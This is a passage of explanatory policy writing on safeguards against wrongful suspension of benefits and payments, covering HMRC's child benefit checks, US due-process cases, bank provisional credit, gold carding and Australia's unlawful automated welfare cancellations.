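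| Hardship override | Signs of serious harm | An official with authority | Inventing a hardship |

### Checking a second source

HMRC's payroll check is the best-documented example of using a second source. Running it before suspending anyone in the 2025 rollout would have removed 5,327 of the 23,794 cases and raised the ineligible share from 38% to 49%. Almost half of the remaining families would still have been eligible, so HMRC would have needed other safeguards too.

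A second data source helps most when it goes wrong for different reasons from the first. Payroll records don't depend on which airport someone used, but a company director's payroll record is weaker evidence of living in the UK, so HMRC's staff took account of directorships in the pilot. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC has also looked at border entry records, self-employed people's tax returns, benefit records and credit reference data. Most of that work is exploratory, and HMRC hasn't yet found another source that reliably improves its decisions about where people live.

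### Asking first or stopping first

Suppose HMRC flags a family with one child and keeps paying for four more weeks while it asks for proof. That costs 4 × £27.05, or £108.20. In the first rollout HMRC found 38% of flagged claimants ineligible, so the expected wrongful payment is about £41 per case. If HMRC stops the payment at once, it has a 59% chance of withholding £108.20 from an eligible family, which is an expected £64. (The other 3% of cases were undecided.)

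HMRC loses the £41 unless it recovers the money, while an eligible family gets its £64 later but bears any harm the delay causes. Asking first is therefore better if withholding a pound for a month does more than about 64p of harm. A well-paid couple might hardly notice the delay, but a single parent who misses a rent payment could easily lose more than the sum withheld.

The comparison leaves out several things:

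- **Recovery.** HMRC can reclaim an overpayment. If it got half the money back, asking first would be better whenever withholding a pound did more than about 32p of harm.
- **Further children.** A family with three children receives £251.40 over four weeks. This raises both sides in the same proportion, but losing £251 is more likely to leave a family unable to pay a bill.
- **Deterrence.** Some people might put off reporting a move if they expected a month's grace. The effect is probably small, because someone who hopes to go undetected for years has little reason to care about one more month.
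- **Speed.** Stopping at once saves money sooner and may produce quicker replies. But it also exposes eligible families to the payer's own delays, and many of those in the first rollout waited longer than four weeks.

Stopping payments sooner saves relatively little. Four weeks' benefit for all 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.4 million at the average family size, or 2.4% of the £60 million that HMRC expects the rollout to save.

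A good second source weakens the case for asking first. Among the cases left after the payroll check, the expected wrongful payment is about £53 and the expected wrongful withholding is about £52, so asking first is justified only if wrongly withholding a pound does slightly more harm than overpaying one. The 59% may also be too high, because HMRC lowered its standard of evidence partway through.

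Nobody has properly tested the effect of notice alone. At the end of October 2025, HMRC opened about 370 cases without suspending payments first, but it also ran a payroll check on those families and sent them a shorter letter, so their results can't isolate that effect. Notice also works only if people respond. During the pilot, HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews but dropped them because few people took part. Under the 2026 process, the later suspension acts as a second warning for people who missed the first letter.

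### Paying until a hearing

In 1968, New York City residents sued after officials ended their welfare payments or threatened to. The city gave seven days' notice and let people object in writing, but they could get a full hearing only after payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

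The Court required the city to explain its reasons and hold a hearing before stopping the payments. Recipients had to be able to speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. Someone who had not made the original decision had to decide the case from the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. Such a hearing would let Ruth mention the hospital before she lost any money, although the person deciding her case would still need a legal basis for an exception.

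Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that governments would respond to the ruling by investigating applicants longer before paying them anything. The objection is serious because *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit and does little for someone waiting for a first payment.

The Court limited the principle six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which concerned disability benefits. It held that the government could stop those payments before a hearing, and it set out three things to weigh:

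- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government.

The justices reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that doctors' written reports were fairly reliable. They were less sure about the error rate. Officials reversed either 58.6% or 3.3% of decisions, depending on which cases one counted. Insurers' overturn rates have the same problem today. Brennan pointed out in dissent that George Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family had to sleep in one bed. The Court had considered the harm to disability claimants in general, and Eldridge's family suffered much more than the typical claimant.

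Medicaid uses a version of the *Goldberg* rule. If Dana asks for a hearing before her coverage is due to end, the state must generally keep her insured until it decides, though it may try to recover the cost if she loses. The possibility of having to repay makes hopeless appeals risky, but it may also deter people with good cases. The rule doesn't help someone whose notice went to an old address.

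### Provisional credit and partial holds

US banks have to do something similar for disputed withdrawals. When a customer reports an electronic withdrawal she didn't authorize, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some transactions, if it first puts the disputed money back in her account. She can spend this provisional credit, but the bank can take it back if it finds no error. If she reports the problem by phone, the bank can require her to confirm it in writing and withhold the credit if she doesn't.

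Provisional credit moves the cost of a slow investigation from the customer to the bank, which gives the bank a reason to finish quickly. But the bank also risks losing the money if a dishonest customer spends the credit and abandons the account. During the pandemic, this kind of fraud was a real concern for banks that issued benefit cards. That concern could justify a careful investigation, but not Bank of America's use of a crude filter instead.

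Holding only the disputed sum also limits the damage, as Thailand's freezes and the Wells Fargo case showed. But it works badly when the customer has little other money in the account, as with Nok's negative balance.

An American debt collection rule protects a minimum amount when a creditor gets a court order against someone's account. The bank must check whether certain federal benefits, such as Social Security, arrived by direct deposit during the previous two months. It must leave the customer free to use that amount, or the whole balance if that is less. The bank does this without being asked, so the rule also protects people who don't know their rights. A fraud hold could leave a week's wages available in the same way, unless the bank had reason to think the wages themselves were stolen.

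### When the payer misses a deadline

A deadline protects people only if missing it has a consequence, as with Thailand's seven-day limit on holds and the automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage. Under a Michigan law, a routine request for prior authorization counts as approved if the insurer doesn't act on it within seven days. Missing WISeR's 72-hour target has no such consequence.

An insurer running out of time can avoid automatic approval by refusing the request or asking for another document. Regulators could look for this by counting refusals issued in the last few hours before the deadline. Where the treatment might harm the patient, an outside reviewer is safer than automatic approval, because a missed deadline shows only that the insurer was slow.

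### Exempting doctors with good records

An insurer can also skip the check for doctors whose requests it nearly always approves, a practice known as gold carding. A 2021 Texas law exempts a doctor from prior authorization for a particular service if the insurer approved at least 90% of that doctor's requests for it over six months. The insurer can later review a random sample of the doctor's cases and withdraw the exemption.

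The state insurance department found that only about 3% of Texas doctors had qualified after the first few years. Many doctors don't make enough requests for the same service to the same insurer to qualify. Texas has since lengthened the review period to a year, which should help.

Small numbers also make the test unreliable. With five requests, a doctor can reach 90% only if the insurer approves all five. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 95% of the time would have a 77% chance of passing, and one whose requests deserve it 80% of the time would have a 33% chance. The test also rewards doctors for avoiding unusual cases. Irene's doctor could protect his exemption by not requesting her injection.

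### Hardship overrides

If the other safeguards fail, an official may still be able to step in because of the harm. In the US, the Taxpayer Advocate Service can order the IRS to release seized property or take other action when a taxpayer faces "significant hardship". Unlike in an ordinary appeal, the taxpayer doesn't have to show that the IRS made a mistake.

Some of the best evidence on this kind of interview comes from Australia. When job seekers on benefits keep missing compulsory tasks, officials from Services Australia, the national benefits agency, interview them to find out whether they can manage the tasks. Job seekers who can't manage them return to good standing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that in one three-month period in 2024, 61% of the findings that someone couldn't manage the tasks were due to newly disclosed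 information. The private companies that set the tasks had often recorded only brief, generic notes.

The interviews bring out facts missing from the file. But in the cases the investigators examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could argue for themselves and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives. People too ill or ashamed to explain the problem may be the least likely to get the override, even though they may need it most.

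### How Australia lost a discretion

Those interviews are part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018. Job seekers receive a demerit for missing a task, such as an appointment, without a valid reason. After five demerits and two reviews, they enter a penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment the first time they miss a task without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment the second time. The third time, Services Australia cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

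Until April 2022, the statute required officials to impose these penalties on anyone without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected someone's excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The bill's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, then left its procedures and software unchanged. When an official rejected an excuse and recorded the missed task, the computer immediately canceled the payment without giving officials an opportunity to consider the new question.

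The department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that the software canceled payments automatically, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR told the ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it hadn't planned any changes. Its quality checks missed the problem, and when it eventually identified the error, it was slow to stop the cancellations.

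The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the department paused cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which an official exercising the discretion could have taken into account.

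The department's compensation decisions suggest how often the missing step would have protected people's payments. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By December 1, 2025, it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, or 68%. That share may be higher than it would have been in 2023, because the reviewers were correcting a public failure and may have been more generous than an official would have been then.

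The department had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks' income they had lost. Those who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, sometimes more than three years after the event. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because the agencies had caused the error. His office also recommended that job seekers in the penalty zone ideally get five days to respond before the system suspends their payments. Five days of the standard benefit is roughly A$255 to A$300, so the government could lose only a small amount by waiting.

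In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The government also announced A$44 million to repair the system, mostly to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

### The restart in October 2026

DEWR resumed two of the paused powers on October 26, 2026. It can again cancel the payments of people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, and suspend the payments of people who refuse a job. The cancellation power that the agencies used unlawfully is still paused. Duggan, who heads the department, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it will stay paused until the necessary safeguards are in place, which the department expects in early 2027.

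In 2022, Parliament also required the department to set rules protecting people who use its digital services. Those rules were still in draft when the two powers returned. The department has begun inviting people to claim compensation, and it now also accepts claims for non-financial loss.

Five advocacy groups oppose the restart. In a joint statement published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they say that officials canceled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules that were returning. That is far more than the 964 people in the ombudsman's investigation. Many of the recipients may have found work and no longer needed the benefit, but a rule that cancels payments after four weeks of silence can't distinguish them from people who are ill or homeless. The groups also say that callers to the department's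 help line routinely wait more than three hours.

Suspensions for missed tasks continued throughout the reviews. ACOSS (2025), a national welfare council and one of the five groups, counted a million suspensions in a year. These groups want to abolish the framework, but their questions about suspensions are reasonable, because a lawful decision about cancellation comes too late for someone who has already gone without rent money.

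### A right to be an exception

Australia's Parliament allowed officials to make exceptions, but Cen and Raghavan argue that the people affected should have a right to be considered for one. Under their proposal, a decision-maker may not presume that a data-driven rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker must make a reasonable effort to rule out that this person is an exception. Someone who receives this consideration may still get an unfavorable decision.

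How much effort is reasonable depends on harm, individualization and uncertainty. Choosing which advertisement to show someone can do little harm and needs hardly any thought, but stopping someone's only income needs a good deal. Individualization is how far the rule takes account of the facts that matter about this person. Orla's travel match takes little account of her circumstances, because it contains nothing about where she lives. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains, and more data doesn't always reduce it, as with Walter's predicted stay. If the possible harm and the doubt are both serious, the decision-maker shouldn't rely on the rule alone.

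The proposal best fits the rules it was written for, which are those that computers learn from data. Nobody voted for a bank's fraud threshold, so the bank has little basis for objecting that exceptions undermine it. But a legislature chose Ruth's eight-week limit, and an official who ignored it whenever it seemed unfair would be taking a power that the law had given to someone else, as Schauer warned. For statutes, the legislature should create the exception itself, as Australia's did.

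The right to individual attention doesn't require the same effort for everyone, which helps answer critics who object that it costs too much. Amir has 135 seconds per case, and giving every tenant an hour would require about 27 times as many caseworkers. A payer that skips the checks also often has to spend staff time on the cases later. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, almost one for every family whose payments it suspended.

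Exceptions also make decisions less consistent. The Australian interviews suggest that two tenants with the same illness may get different answers because one explains it better. Written reasons and random checks of past exceptions would help. When a payer keeps making the same exception, it should change the rule so that future hospital patients don't have to argue for one.

Some people will also lie to get an exception. Suppose Ruth's office stops 1,000 tenants' allowances, and 50 of them are people the rule was not meant to reach. Forty of the 50 ask for an exception and get it. Another 95 tenants ask without a good reason, and the office wrongly approves 19 of them, so almost a third of its 59 exceptions are mistakes. But if a wrongful stop costs a tenant £2,000 and a wrongful exception costs the office £500, the exceptions prevent £80,000 of harm and lose £9,500. Reviewing all 135 requests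 at £50 each adds £6,750, which brings the total cost to £16,250. The exception path is still clearly worthwhile, though it wouldn't be if a wrongful stop cost a tenant only £100.

The office can reduce the lying by asking for facts it can check with someone else, such as the dates of a hospital stay. It should be careful about asking for much more, because every extra document will also exclude some of the 40.

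### When stopping first is better

Stopping a payment first makes sense when the money would be hard to recover and a short delay would do little harm. Medicare's advances during the Change Healthcare outage, by contrast, were not hard to recover. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 5% chance that a scammer has tricked a customer into sending £20,000. Letting the payment go has an expected cost of £1,000. If a one-day hold causes an honest customer £100 of trouble, its expected cost is £95, so the bank should hold the payment even though it is probably genuine. That could change if the customer is due to complete a house purchase that afternoon.

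A block or denial can also protect someone other than the payer, such as a taxpayer whose refund a thief has claimed. A patient can't undo a risky, unnecessary operation that an insurer approved automatically.

The strength of the evidence matters as well. A confirmed report of a stolen card justifies blocking it immediately, because almost every later purchase will be fraudulent. A missing return flight is much weaker evidence, and a family receiving £27.05 a week can't wrongly collect much before HMRC finds out the truth.

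A payer that stops a payment before checking it should keep the hold short and narrow. The bank in the £20,000 example can hold that one transfer and leave the customer's wages and rent payments alone. Someone with the authority to release the money should phone her the same day. If the bank can't staff these calls, a one-day hold may last a week, and the £100 in the calculation is too low.
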